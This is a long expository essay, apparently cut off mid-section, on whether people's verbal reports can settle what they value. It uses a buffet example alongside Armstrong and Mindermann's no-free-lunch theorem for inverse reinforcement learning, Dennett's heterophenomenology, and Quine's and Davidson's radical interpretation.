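# Verbal reports as behavior: what people's words can and cannot settle about their values

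## Inferring values from behavior, and the case for asking people

Value inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists do this when they estimate consumers' preferences from purchases, and computer scientists do it when they write programs that learn the purpose of a task by observing someone perform it. Both groups have to account for people's mistakes, because an action that reflects what a person values can look the same as a failure to pursue it. Asking the person is the obvious remedy, but answering is also something the person does, so it can involve mistakes too.

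A person at a buffet takes cake rather than fruit, then says "I prefer fruit". The diner may want cake and have misreported, repeating out of habit an answer learned in childhood. Or they may want fruit but be weak-willed near cake. Or they may want cake and also want to seem healthy, in which case both the choice and the statement served their aims. The best food for a considerate host to serve next time depends on which explanation is right, and the host can't tell from this episode alone.

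### Reward functions, planners and policies

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define terms for stating such explanations exactly. A reward function, R, formally represents what a person values by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner, p, is whatever turns those values into behavior, including the person's biases and mistakes. The policy, π, is what the person would do or say in every situation. A planner and a reward function that together produce the policy, so that p(R) = π, form a planner–reward pair, which is one complete explanation of the person.

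The diner's policy is to take the cake at the buffet and, when asked afterwards, to say "I prefer fruit". Each pair below produces this policy. The scores are illustrative, and any action missing from a row scores 0.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cake, misreports | Taking cake scores 1 | Takes the higher-scoring food; gives a stock answer when someone asks |
| Wants fruit, is weak-willed | Taking fruit scores 1 | Takes cake whenever cake is in reach; names the higher-scoring food when someone asks |
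| Wants cake and wants to seem healthy | Taking cake scores 1; saying "I prefer fruit" scores 1 | Always does whatever scores highest |

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well. The last row contains no error, because once the reward function can score an utterance, a false statement can be as rational as any other act.

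Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer the reward function R behind a record of someone's behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down R, and a program finds by trial and error a policy π that scores well on it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL and its counterpart in economics, and find that both start by assuming people choose to maximize their expected reward. They describe what they believe is the largest published application, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

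A record of people's behavior is often enough to predict what they will do in familiar circumstances, without inferring a reward function. But Rawat and Rust point out that judging whether a change would leave people better off requires knowing their preferences. They give the example of economists who estimated what Danish car owners want in order to compare tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine that only imitates a person cannot outperform that person.

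The assumption of rationality settles p in advance, and this is what lets the researcher solve for R. Few researchers take it literally. A common softer version, noisy rationality, has people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action)

On this model, people usually take the better option and sometimes slip, and the slips average out over many observations. Mistakes that repeat cause problems. If the diner wants fruit but gives in to cake every evening, a program that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the diner loves cake, and each further evening will strengthen that conclusion. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, human departures from rationality are often systematic in this way. Some researchers have therefore written particular biases into the planner, such as a tendency to overweight immediate pleasures,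 and inferred the bias and the preference together. That helps when someone has already recognized the bias, but it doesn't explain how they recognized it.

### Harmless and serious ambiguity

Some of the uncertainty about R is harmless. If cake scores 1 and fruit scores 0, multiplying both scores by five and adding five gives 10 and 5, which leaves the diner's ranking unchanged. No observation could distinguish the two versions.

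More observation can resolve another part of the uncertainty. A diner who takes the cake may like cake or may just take the nearest plate, and a host can find out which by moving the plates. Armstrong and Mindermann, who take this distinction from earlier work by Amin and Singh, say that varying the environment widely enough resolves such cases, provided the person acts optimally in every environment.

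The serious ambiguity appears when that proviso fails. If the diner takes cake wherever the plates stand, the host learns something about the diner's policy but still can't tell whether it reflects the diner's values or weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of the policy would not settle this. A wrong guess can lead to very large regret, which they define as the difference between what the best possible policy would achieve by the person's real values and what the chosen policy achieves. For example, a host who mistakes the diner's weakness for their values will keep serving cake to someone who wishes it were not there.

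*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an artificial case in which nothing about an agent is hidden, yet its values are still ambiguous. The agent, H, is programmed only to press one button over and over, change to a second button when an outsider presses a switch, and change back when the switch is pressed again. Perhaps H values the first button and the switch overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps H values the second button, and the switch frees it from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button H enjoys, and H is rational throughout. The sight of cake could affect the diner in any of these ways. It might overpower a wish for fruit, free the diner from a show of healthy eating, or change what the diner wants while the cake is in view.

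One reader of the post objected that H has no values to find. A retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses its button, but nobody thinks the pen has preferences. The reply was that many human values, those people have not examined much, behave like H's. The objection seems right about H, which is too simple to want anything. It is weaker when applied to the diner, because everyone, including the diner, assumes the diner wants something.

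Another reader proposed watching for longer. A small child who is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket may at first eat the cricket and cry. But if by the fiftieth trial the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, we can reasonably infer that the child prefers cupcakes. This inference assumes that people learn from their mistakes when a situation repeats. That is hard to doubt in the child's case, but a weak-willed adult may repeat the same mistake for decades, and the same method would then misidentify what the adult prefers.

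### Why ask

For much of the twentieth century, economists who followed the principle of revealed preference took choices as their only evidence of what people want. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen argued that there are other sources of information about preference.

*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter on theories of rational choice, recounts Sen's argument that saying behavior "reveals" a preference assumes an inner state for it to reveal. Theorists who hoped to avoid inner states by speaking only of choices therefore still rely on them. Whether a given action expresses that inner state is an empirical question, because the person may be acting strategically and may want to conceal some of their preferences.

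People's choices can mislead an observer even when they aren't acting strategically. Suppose an employer receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks the top one without opening either, because the employer likes taking whatever is on top. An observer might wrongly conclude that the employer prefers that candidate. Beliefs also complicate the inference, because choices depend on what people believe as well as what they prefer. The diner may have taken the cake because the fruit looked like wax. A host could discover this by watching the diner at many buffets, but asking would be quicker.

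The dispute reflects a disagreement about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs only re-describe people's behavior, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena, on a par with unobservable things in physics such as electrons. They defend mentalism because it fits scientific practice better. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* reaches a compatible conclusion from within economics, arguing that economic models need mental preferences as well as observed choices, and that economists should consider models in which people choose something other than what they mentally prefer. If a preference were only a summary of behavior, the rows of the table above would be different notations for the same facts, and it would make no sense to ask which is correct.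 Asking the diner makes sense only if there is a fact about the diner that the answer can get right or wrong.

Sen's argument supports asking people what they prefer, but it also applies to their answers. People can conceal a preference with a sentence at least as easily as with a choice, and they usually give up less by doing so. For example, the diner can say "I prefer fruit" and still eat the cake.

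### What it means to treat a report as behavior

A verbal report here is anything a person says or writes that states or implies what they want or value. Treating it as behavior means including it in the person's policy, along with everything else they do, and asking which values and errors would produce it.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner took the idea much further in *Verbal Behavior* (Skinner, 1957). According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation, the book began with a challenge from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who granted that science might explain most human behavior but made an exception for speech. Whitehead invited Skinner to account for his sitting there and saying that no black scorpion was falling on the table. Skinner started writing the next morning and took more than twenty years to finish. He defines verbal behavior as "behavior reinforced through the mediation of other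 persons", but warns that the definition needs refinement (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2024).

Reaching for bread gets the bread, but saying "Bread, please" gets it only if somebody passes it. Because speech has its effects through listeners, a person can acquire a habit of saying whatever listeners reward. Saying "I prefer fruit" may bring a diner fruit, approval, or an end to the conversation, and only the first of these rewards depends on the diner wanting fruit. It is therefore an everyday possibility that the diner said it to seem healthy.

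Skinner also held a stronger thesis, which the argument about values does not need. According to Noam Chomsky's critical *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Skinner aimed to give a complete account of what controls speech, using notions from animal experiments such as stimulus, reinforcement and deprivation. Someone can reject that program entirely, believe that sentences have meanings and speakers have beliefs, and still notice that people say false things about what they want.

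The philosopher Daniel Dennett's method, heterophenomenology, is a closer model. *Who's on First?* (Dennett, 2003) presents it as a way to study consciousness scientifically from the outside while taking the subject's own point of view as seriously as possible. The investigator records what subjects say about their experience, along with their other behavior, the experimental setting and any brain data, and interprets the subjects as having beliefs about their experience. According to Closer to Truth's *Dennett's Heterophenomenology*, the investigator treats sincere reports as data to explain, without assuming that they are true of an inner reality.

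Dennett writes about experience, but his method extends fairly easily to preferences. The investigator records that the diner claims to prefer fruit, then looks for the best explanation of the claim. One possible explanation is that the diner does prefer fruit, which the investigator neither rules out nor favors in advance. *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, a philosopher's comment on Dennett, adds that what a researcher concludes from a report should depend on the total linguistic, behavioral and neurological evidence. On that view, a report may deserve much more trust in one setting than in another.

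We can accept that words have meaning and that most people are honest most of the time, and still need to show that a report is good evidence. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often people make the report when it is true than when it is false. Suppose that nine in ten people who want fruit say so when asked, and that nine in ten people who want cake also claim to want fruit. Hearing the claim should then leave a listener's opinion unchanged. If only one in ten of the people who want cake makes the claim, hearing it multiplies the odds in favor of fruit by nine, even though the sentence means the same thing in both cases.

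To measure those proportions, a researcher would first have to sort people into those who want fruit and those who want cake. The researcher could sort them by what they eat, which assumes that they are not weak-willed, or by what they say, which assumes that they report correctly. The researcher needs a normative assumption from outside the record of behavior, one that favors one planner–reward pair over another although both predict the same behavior. People seem to make such assumptions about each other's speech all the time, mostly without noticing. Which of these assumptions would narrow the explanations of what the diner ate and said, and what reason is there to believe them?

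## Why speech leaves the ambiguity in place

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in two lines that even a person's complete policy does not determine their values. The proof is about actions in general, so it applies to talking as fully as to eating.

### The theorem and its proof

The person takes one action in each situation, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function from reward functions to policies, so it determines what the person does with the values they have and what they would have done with any others. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task easier by supposing that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy π. The observer can then predict every action, so watching for longer would teach them nothing.

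The observer now looks for planner–reward pairs that fit π. Theorem 1 of the paper describes how little this requirement excludes:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove it, pick any reward function R and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. The second half of the theorem, that any planner capable of producing π produces it from some reward function, is true by definition. So requiring a planner and reward function to fit the evidence excludes no reward functions, and excludes only the planners that could not produce π from any reward function.

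The paper presents the theorem as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without a further premise. Here the facts are the person's behavior, the conclusion is what would be good by the person's own values, and the missing premise concerns the planner.

### Adding words to the record

Let each action be a pair (d, u), where d is a deed and u is an utterance, with silence counting as an utterance. The diner's action at the buffet becomes (take cake, "I prefer fruit"). The policy π gives a deed and an utterance for every situation, and the reward function scores these combinations. The proof stays the same because it doesn't depend on what the actions consist of, and the planner that returns π regardless of its input still does so.

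Asking the diner more questions would not remove the ambiguity. The host could ask whether the diner meant it, would say the same in private, or wishes they had taken the fruit. Each question is just another situation, and the policy already includes the diner's answer to it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a description of the situation can include everything that happened earlier, so the policy also covers what the diner would say when asked a second time, after a week's thought, or under oath. The theorem applies even to an observer who knows all of these answers. A real host knows only a few of them, and so has at least as many explanations left to choose from.

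*Normative assumptions*, a blog post that uses the same framework, considers a practical version of this remedy, which is to build a database of statements labeled as lies or half-truths and train a machine to discount similar ones. The post objects that the labels are statements too, so the database is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". Having other people do the labeling only uses some people's biased remarks to judge those of others.

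### Counting the explanations

A small example shows what we learn from an answer. Suppose the diner visits only one buffet in their life, wants either cake or fruit, and takes one of the two. A planner assigns a food choice to each of the two possible reward functions, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 planners. One takes what the diner wants, one takes what the diner doesn't want, one always takes cake, and one always takes fruit.

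Four planners and two reward functions make eight planner–reward pairs. When the diner takes the cake, four of the eight fit that choice, two for each reward function. If the diner wants cake, the planner may be the one that takes what the diner wants or the one that always takes cake. If the diner wants fruit, the planner may be the one that takes what the diner doesn't want or the one that always takes cake.

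Now add the utterances "I prefer cake" and "I prefer fruit". Each planner has to specify one of four combinations of deed and utterance for each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners and 32 pairs. The diner takes cake and says "I prefer fruit". A pair fits if its planner produces that combination from the diner's actual values. What the planner would have produced from the other values can be any of the four combinations, and each of these gives a different account of the diner:

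| With the other values, the diner would have produced | If the diner wants cake | If the diner wants fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, "I prefer cake" | Always takes cake; says the opposite of what they want | Always takes cake; reports honestly |
| Cake, "I prefer fruit" | Does and says the same whatever they want | Does and says the same whatever they want |
| Fruit, "I prefer cake" | Takes what they want; says the opposite | Takes the opposite of what they want; reports honestly |
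| Fruit, "I prefer fruit" | Takes what they want; always claims to prefer fruit | Takes the opposite of what they want; always claims to prefer fruit |

Eight pairs fit, four for each reward function. The two familiar ones are the diner who wants cake and gives a stock answer, at the bottom of the middle column, and the weak-willed diner who wants fruit, at the top of the last column.

Sixteen of the 32 pairs fit the deed alone, and the diner's answer cut them to eight by ruling out four cake pairs and four fruit pairs. If all the pairs were equally likely beforehand, the odds between cake and fruit are still even. If the host began by thinking fruit three times as likely as cake, and gave the planners equal weight, the odds are still three to one for fruit.

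Recording more of what the diner says still leaves as many planners that fit a desire for cake as fit a desire for fruit. Suppose the host records the deed and the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. This allows 2,048 possible records and more than four million planners. Whichever record the diner produces, 2,048 planners connect it to a desire for cake and 2,048 connect it to a desire for fruit. Excluding planners that ignore the diner's values doesn't help either. In the table, this removes the second row and leaves three pairs on each side.

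Armstrong and Mindermann give the general formula behind this. How strongly a policy supports a reward function depends on

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. In the buffet case each P(π | R, p) is 1 if the planner turns R into the observed behavior and 0 if it doesn't. With sixteen equally likely planners, the sum is 4/16 for cake and 4/16 for fruit. Equal weights are only one choice, of course. A host who gives honest planners more weight will move toward fruit on hearing the answer. But the formula has no value at all until someone supplies P(p), and the record of what the diner does and says doesn't supply it.

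### Degenerate explanations of a talker

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs, so the planner in the proof, which ignores its input, is not an isolated trick. Someone can construct each pair from any policy without learning anything about the person.

In the first, the reward function is zero everywhere and the planner produces π regardless. The diner values nothing. They still say "I prefer fruit", but the words are just behavior the planner produces and express no preference. The same is true of any later insistence that they really do care about fruit.

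The second pair uses a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, the diner wanted to take the cake and wanted to say "I prefer fruit", each for its own sake, and never makes a mistake. If the diner later says "I was weak, I should have had the fruit", they wanted to say that too, and saying it also earns a reward of 1.

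The third pair reverses both signs of the second. The reward function gives −1 to everything the person does, and the planner always picks the action that scores lowest. Under this pair, the diner hates everything they eat and say, but eats and says it anyway.

Sign reversal also works on sensible explanations. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward function the way p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits a policy, then (−p, −R) fits it too, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose a second diner chooses fruit at every meal, says "I prefer fruit" and asks the host to buy more of it. The obvious reading is that they like fruit and are fairly good at getting it. On the reversed reading, they hate fruit but can't stop themselves from eating it, saying they prefer it and asking for more. Both readings predict the same meals and the same sentences.

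### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference, called Occam's razor, seems well suited to ruling out the theory that the diner hates everything they do. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about whether it can.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Two short pieces of extra code can turn the simplest pair that fits the person's policy, π, into a degenerate pair. The first applies the pair's planner to its reward function, which yields π. The second turns π into a degenerate pair, for instance by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward function of zero. Each degenerate pair is therefore more complex than the simplest fitting pair by at most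 a small constant, c, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations of any policy (Proposition 7). Sign reversal needs only the code for two minus signs, so a reversed pair is about as complex as the original (Proposition 8).

Speech changes neither result. A person who talks has a more complicated policy than one who doesn't, and every explanation has to be long enough to generate the talk. But the degenerate pairs already contain the policy, so they need nothing more to account for the talk.

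Both propositions depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true explanation and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the results to reasonable languages, meaning those in which the steps above are short to write, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Explanations that are "about as complex" as each other can also differ in probability. Under the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a two-bit gap would make one explanation four times as likely as another, and a ten-bit gap about a thousand times. The proofs show that the gap between a pair and its reversal is at most c, but not which of the two is shorter, and a host who relied on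 those few bits would be relying on a detail of the programming language.

Several changes to the measure fail to remove the ambiguity. The second degenerate pair looks slow to run, since the greedy planner has to consult the whole policy again for every action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a penalty on running time would not solve the problem. The pair with zero reward runs as fast as the policy itself, and a small change to the planner speeds up the other two. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone fails because zero is as simple as a reward function can be, and limiting the planner alone fails because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex also fails, because it is easy to build a patchwork that meets the requirement. For a talker, one patchwork treats everything the person does in reply to a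 question as meaningless output and everything else they do as valued for its own sake.

So far this shows that bad explanations are simple. That would matter less if a reasonable explanation were simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann call an explanation reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about when people are being irrational. They believe that such an explanation isn't simpler, but they argue for this (their Conjecture 9) without proving it. They can't define "reasonable" formally, and they point out that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

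Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments. The first is that human error is complicated. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a person would have to include the size of every such effect. The second is that judgments of rationality depend on accidents of culture and circumstance. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviors in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of a well-known decision puzzle changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. Even people's assessments of their own values shift with the order of the questions, so Armstrong and Mindermann think a researcher can't simply adopt a person's own account of which of their acts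 were mistakes. The third is that people have looked for a simple way to separate values from errors for thousands of years and haven't found one.

The first argument is weaker than it looks. If people are complicated, so are their policies, and the shortest way to describe a complicated policy might be to describe the person's real planner and real reward function and apply one to the other. The descriptions of the degenerate pairs would then have to contain the true pair, which would make them slightly longer. Similarly, in physics, "the laws of nature are whatever makes these events happen" fits every observation, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. Simplicity often seems useful for understanding people, too. When a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, and only in public, the theory that he wants admiration needs fewer extra assumptions than the theory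 that he cares, and many of us would accept it for that reason.

The best reply is that a planner–reward pair contains more information than the policy, because it also specifies which acts are mistakes and how bad they are. Unless a short program can compute those facts from the policy, the reasonable pair must be longer. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists. Even if the conjecture is false, a strict preference for short programs would leave the man's reversed explanation within a few symbols of the true one's length. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* attributes the difficulty to the purpose of the explanation. People normally attribute desires to each other to predict behavior, and simplicity serves that purpose well. Attributing desires in order to satisfy them is a different task, because two explanations that make identical predictions can call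 for opposite actions.

### What a wrong choice could cost

A host might give up on finding the right explanation and look for a course of action that is tolerable under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that limits how well this can work. Whatever policy π the host follows, there is some reward function R for which

regret of π under R ≥ ½ × (the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function).

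The half comes from reversing the sign of a reward function. Under the reward function for which the worst possible policy does worst, the host's policy scores somewhere between that policy's score and the best attainable score. If it scores in the lower half of this range, it falls short of the best score by at least half the range. If it scores in the upper half, we can reverse the sign of the reward function, and the policy that was worst then beats the host's by at least half the range.

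At the buffet, suppose a full plate of the food the diner wants is worth 1 and a full plate of the other food is worth 0. A host who serves only cake could lose a full point. A host who serves half a plate of each is certain to lose half a point, and by the theorem no plan guarantees a smaller loss. The bound covers every reward function, including those that nobody takes seriously, so hosts won't necessarily do this badly in practice. But if the host can't exclude any reward function, caution alone won't protect the diner from this loss.

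### Two meanings of "the same planner"

One objection is that choosing food and answering a question seem like separate activities, and the part of a person that talks may not share the weaknesses of the part that reaches for cake. Whether this matters depends on what it means for one planner to produce both the choice and the answer.

Formally, the planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, and the policy includes utterances. If separate brain systems govern eating and talking, the planner is both systems together. The sixteen planners in the buffet case already allow for this, because they pair each of the four ways of choosing a food with each of the four ways of choosing a sentence. The theorem is therefore not a claim about psychology, and no discovery about how people produce speech could refute it.

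In the other, substantive sense, words and deeds share a planner if they come from common processes and go wrong together. A diner who wants to look healthy may understate how much they like cake and also take a smaller slice, so the same motive distorts both. A diner whose only trouble is impulse control may grab the cake and then describe their preference accurately. How far words and deeds go wrong together probably varies between people, and may vary between topics for the same person. This empirical question matters because a report can correct the impression a choice gives only if the same mistake doesn't affect both.

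The formal result holds even when the two systems are entirely separate, because the host can't tell from their separateness alone which one to trust. In the table, the honest talker who always takes cake has a counterpart who also always takes cake but says the opposite of what they want. A shared mechanism doesn't guarantee that words match actions either. Language models are an extreme case because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes, they have no strong distinction between acting and communicating in conversation. Yet *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that their descriptions of their own behavior mostly describe AI models in general.

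### The objection that these explanations are absurd

Most people's first reaction to the reversed diner is that nobody is like that. One reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* objected that someone who goes to the store for milk can know that this is why they went, even though a philosopher could construct a theory on which they detest milk and went for other reasons. We can also tell that a particular man is bald without a definition of baldness that settles every case.

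The objection is right that these explanations are absurd. But they fit every observation and are about as simple as their rivals, so we must be judging them by some other standard, such as the belief that people mostly pursue what they want, or that nobody wants to say "please pass the salt" purely for its own sake. These beliefs are normative assumptions. They may well be true, and the shopper may know that they wanted milk. But a stranger who had only the shopper's movements and statements, and didn't already share our ideas about people, couldn't work out from them that the shopper wanted milk.

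A reader of *Normative assumptions* illustrates this with the money pump, a standard demonstration of irrationality. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and repeat the cycle until the money runs out. This would not be a mistake for a person who enjoyed the swaps and regarded the payments as the price of entertainment. We reject that reading because people don't generally care about such things, but what people care about is what the observer was trying to find out.

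The post describes three experiments in which a person's offer for a product depends on something other than the product. In the first, the person has just heard an irrelevant number. In the second, the seller has insulted or complimented them. In the third, the seller has done so while the exchange is being broadcast to the world. The post counts the first effect as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. The offer could shift by the same amount in all three, so we tell them apart using a view we already hold about which circumstances a sensible person may care about.

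### What the theorem leaves open

Some assumptions are still better than others. The theorem concerns an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, and people seldom start from there. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair", because there are many options between assuming nothing and assuming that people are rational apart from random slips. They hope that a few modest assumptions, with enough data, would resolve the remaining ambiguity. They also leave open whether details of a person's internal workings could help, and sketch the idea with an imaginary poker player called Alice.

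Other researchers have begun to work out what can be inferred under particular assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person is learning to act well, rather than already doing so. In one version, the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning their average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks toward zero. In another, the learner gradually approaches noisy rationality. The paper proves that these assumptions, though weaker than rationality, are enough to guarantee results for some methods of inferring the learner's preferences, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

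Economists can often infer much more from people's choices by fixing a single value in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialized fiction one episode at a time. A reader may pay for an episode because they enjoy it or because they want to reach the next one, and we can't tell which from their choices alone, even if they are rational. The researchers assumed that giving up on the story is worth exactly zero, which let them work out how much each episode was worth in itself. The assumption is small and fairly believable, but they could not have derived it from any amount of reading data.

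*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a different method, which learns to infer rewards from examples of behavior on tasks where the reward is already known or someone can label it. The method relies on correct labels instead of an assumption about the planner. That may be easy to accept for a robot task, but in the diner's case someone would first have to know what a number of people really wanted for dessert.

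Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make the strong assumptions that an AI system chooses optimally by its own standards and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it is observed. They prove that an observer still can't tell from its behavior whether it regards its own decisions as fair or harmful, though the observer can sometimes rule out certain choices in a new setting.

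In the buffet table, a single assumption can settle what the diner wants, so the host has to choose it carefully. If the host assumes that the diner takes what they want, only two of the eight pairs remain, and in both the diner wants cake. If the host assumes instead that the diner reports honestly, two pairs again remain, but in both the diner wants fruit. If the host makes both assumptions, no pair remains, so the diner's behavior refutes the combination but doesn't show which assumption to give up. Assuming honesty also takes for granted that the host knows which food the diner means by "fruit".

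## Working out what the words mean

A host who speaks a guest's language knows what "fruit" means without thinking about it. When the host has never heard the guest's language, the host has to infer both what the guest's words mean and what the guest values from the guest's behavior alone. Requests, like choices, also depend on what people believe. So anyone who infers a speaker's values from a sentence relies on a view of what the words mean and what the speaker believes.

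### Three unknowns in one request

Suppose two lidded dishes stand on the table, one red and one blue. One holds cake and the other holds fruit. The guest says "Tolo", and the host gathers that this is a request for one of the dishes. To make the host's task easier, suppose also that the guest always asks for the dish they think holds the food they want. The host still doesn't know which dish "tolo" refers to, where the guest thinks the fruit is, or which food the guest wants. Two possible answers to each question make eight combinations, and four of them fit the request:

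| "Tolo" means | The guest thinks the fruit is in | The guest wants |
|---|---|---|
| The red dish | The red dish | Fruit |
| The red dish | The blue dish | Cake |
| The blue dish | The blue dish | Fruit |
| The blue dish | The red dish | Cake |

Any two columns determine the third. If the host knows that "tolo" means the red dish and that the guest thinks the fruit is in it, the guest must want fruit. If the host knows instead that the guest wants fruit and thinks it is in the red dish, "tolo" must mean the red dish. And if the host knows what the word means and what the guest wants, the host can work out what the guest believes. One column is not enough, because knowing only that "tolo" means the red dish leaves two rows, one where the guest wants fruit and one where the guest wants cake.

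More requests may not help. Suppose the host changes to glass lids, so the guest can see the food, and moves the food around from day to day. The guest says "tolo" whenever the fruit is in the red dish and "nimo" whenever it is in the blue one. Perhaps "tolo" means the red dish and the guest wants fruit, or perhaps it means the blue dish and the guest wants cake. On both readings the guest sees the food correctly and asks for what they want. Watching what the guest eats would settle this only if the guest isn't weak-willed. The host would do better to try the words away from the table, for instance by holding up a red coat and saying "Tolo?"

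### Radical translation and radical interpretation

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language with no dictionary, no bilingual speaker and no knowledge of any related language. He called this radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai!" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes how the linguist reasons that in the speaker's place she would say "Lo, a rabbit!", and tries that as a translation. She then guesses how to divide such sentences into words, and uses the words to translate sentences about things that neither of them can see. She cannot test these guesses one at a time, because she can make up for a change in one translation by changing others. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals can fit everything the speakers say and do, and that there is no fact about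 which manual is correct.

Donald Davidson, who learned much of his philosophy from Quine, changed the task from translation to interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* points out that someone can know that one sentence translates another without understanding either. Davidson's interpreter therefore tries to work out the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.

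Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* why this evidence is hard to use. People hold a sentence true partly because of what they mean by it and partly because of what they believe. If the speaker says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit passes, the word probably has something to do with rabbits, but only if the speaker believes that a rabbit is passing. Someone who took every rabbit for a spirit might be talking about spirits.

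Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter holds belief fixed while she works out meaning. She assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically (coherence) and, in simple cases, believes what the interpreter would believe in the same position (correspondence). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this charity has nothing to do with goodwill. Davidson thinks that a creature whose behavior shows too little consistency has no thoughts or language to interpret. The interpreter can still decide that a speaker is wrong about a particular rabbit, but she can't start by assuming the speaker is wrong about nearly everything.

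Quine applied the principle of charity less strictly. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, reports that Quine would let the linguist drop the assumption of shared beliefs if that made her account strikingly simpler. Quine also asked her to imagine what she would believe in the speaker's circumstances, which may differ from what she believes now.

Charity about belief doesn't help the host with the glass lids, because on both readings the guest has true beliefs about where the food is. The readings differ only in what the guest's words mean and what the guest wants. To tell them apart, an interpreter needs a theory that includes desire from the start.

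### Davidson's unified theory

Davidson published a first version of such a theory in 1980 and revised it over the next two decades. He modeled it on a method the philosopher Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s for separating belief from desire. Someone who refuses a bet on rain may think rain unlikely or may not care about the prize. Ramsey's method begins by finding an event the person thinks is as likely to happen as not. Suppose a diner prefers cake to fruit but doesn't mind whether the deal is "cake if heads, fruit if tails" or the reverse. If the diner has no feelings about the coin itself, they must think heads and tails equally likely. The observer can then use bets on the coin to measure how much the diner values other outcomes, and use those values to measure the diner's other beliefs.

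Ramsey's method requires coherent preferences. For example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Davidson argues in *Jedinstvena teorija mišljenja, značenja i djelovanja*, a translation of *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (2004), that we couldn't apply the ideas of belief and preference to someone who didn't broadly meet such requirements, so the requirements are not arbitrary.

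But Ramsey's bets are put in words, so an experimenter who offers "cake if heads" assumes that the subject understands the offer as the experimenter does. Davidson notes that experiments have repeatedly cast doubt on this assumption. He therefore begins with the simpler fact that the speaker would rather have one sentence true than another. In principle, an interpreter could know this without knowing what either sentence means. The rest of the theory has three steps.

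The interpreter first looks for the logical connectives, which are words such as "and", "or" and "not". Davidson uses a rule from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, on which the desirability of a sentence is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. For any sentence s, this gives

prob(s) × des(s) + prob(not s) × des(not s) = des(s or not s).

The right-hand side is the desirability of a tautology, a statement that is bound to be true. Jeffrey sets it at 0 because nobody gains anything from a tautology, so the desirabilities of s and its negation can't both be above 0 or both below it. For example, a guest who would welcome the news that there is fruit can't also welcome the news that there is none.

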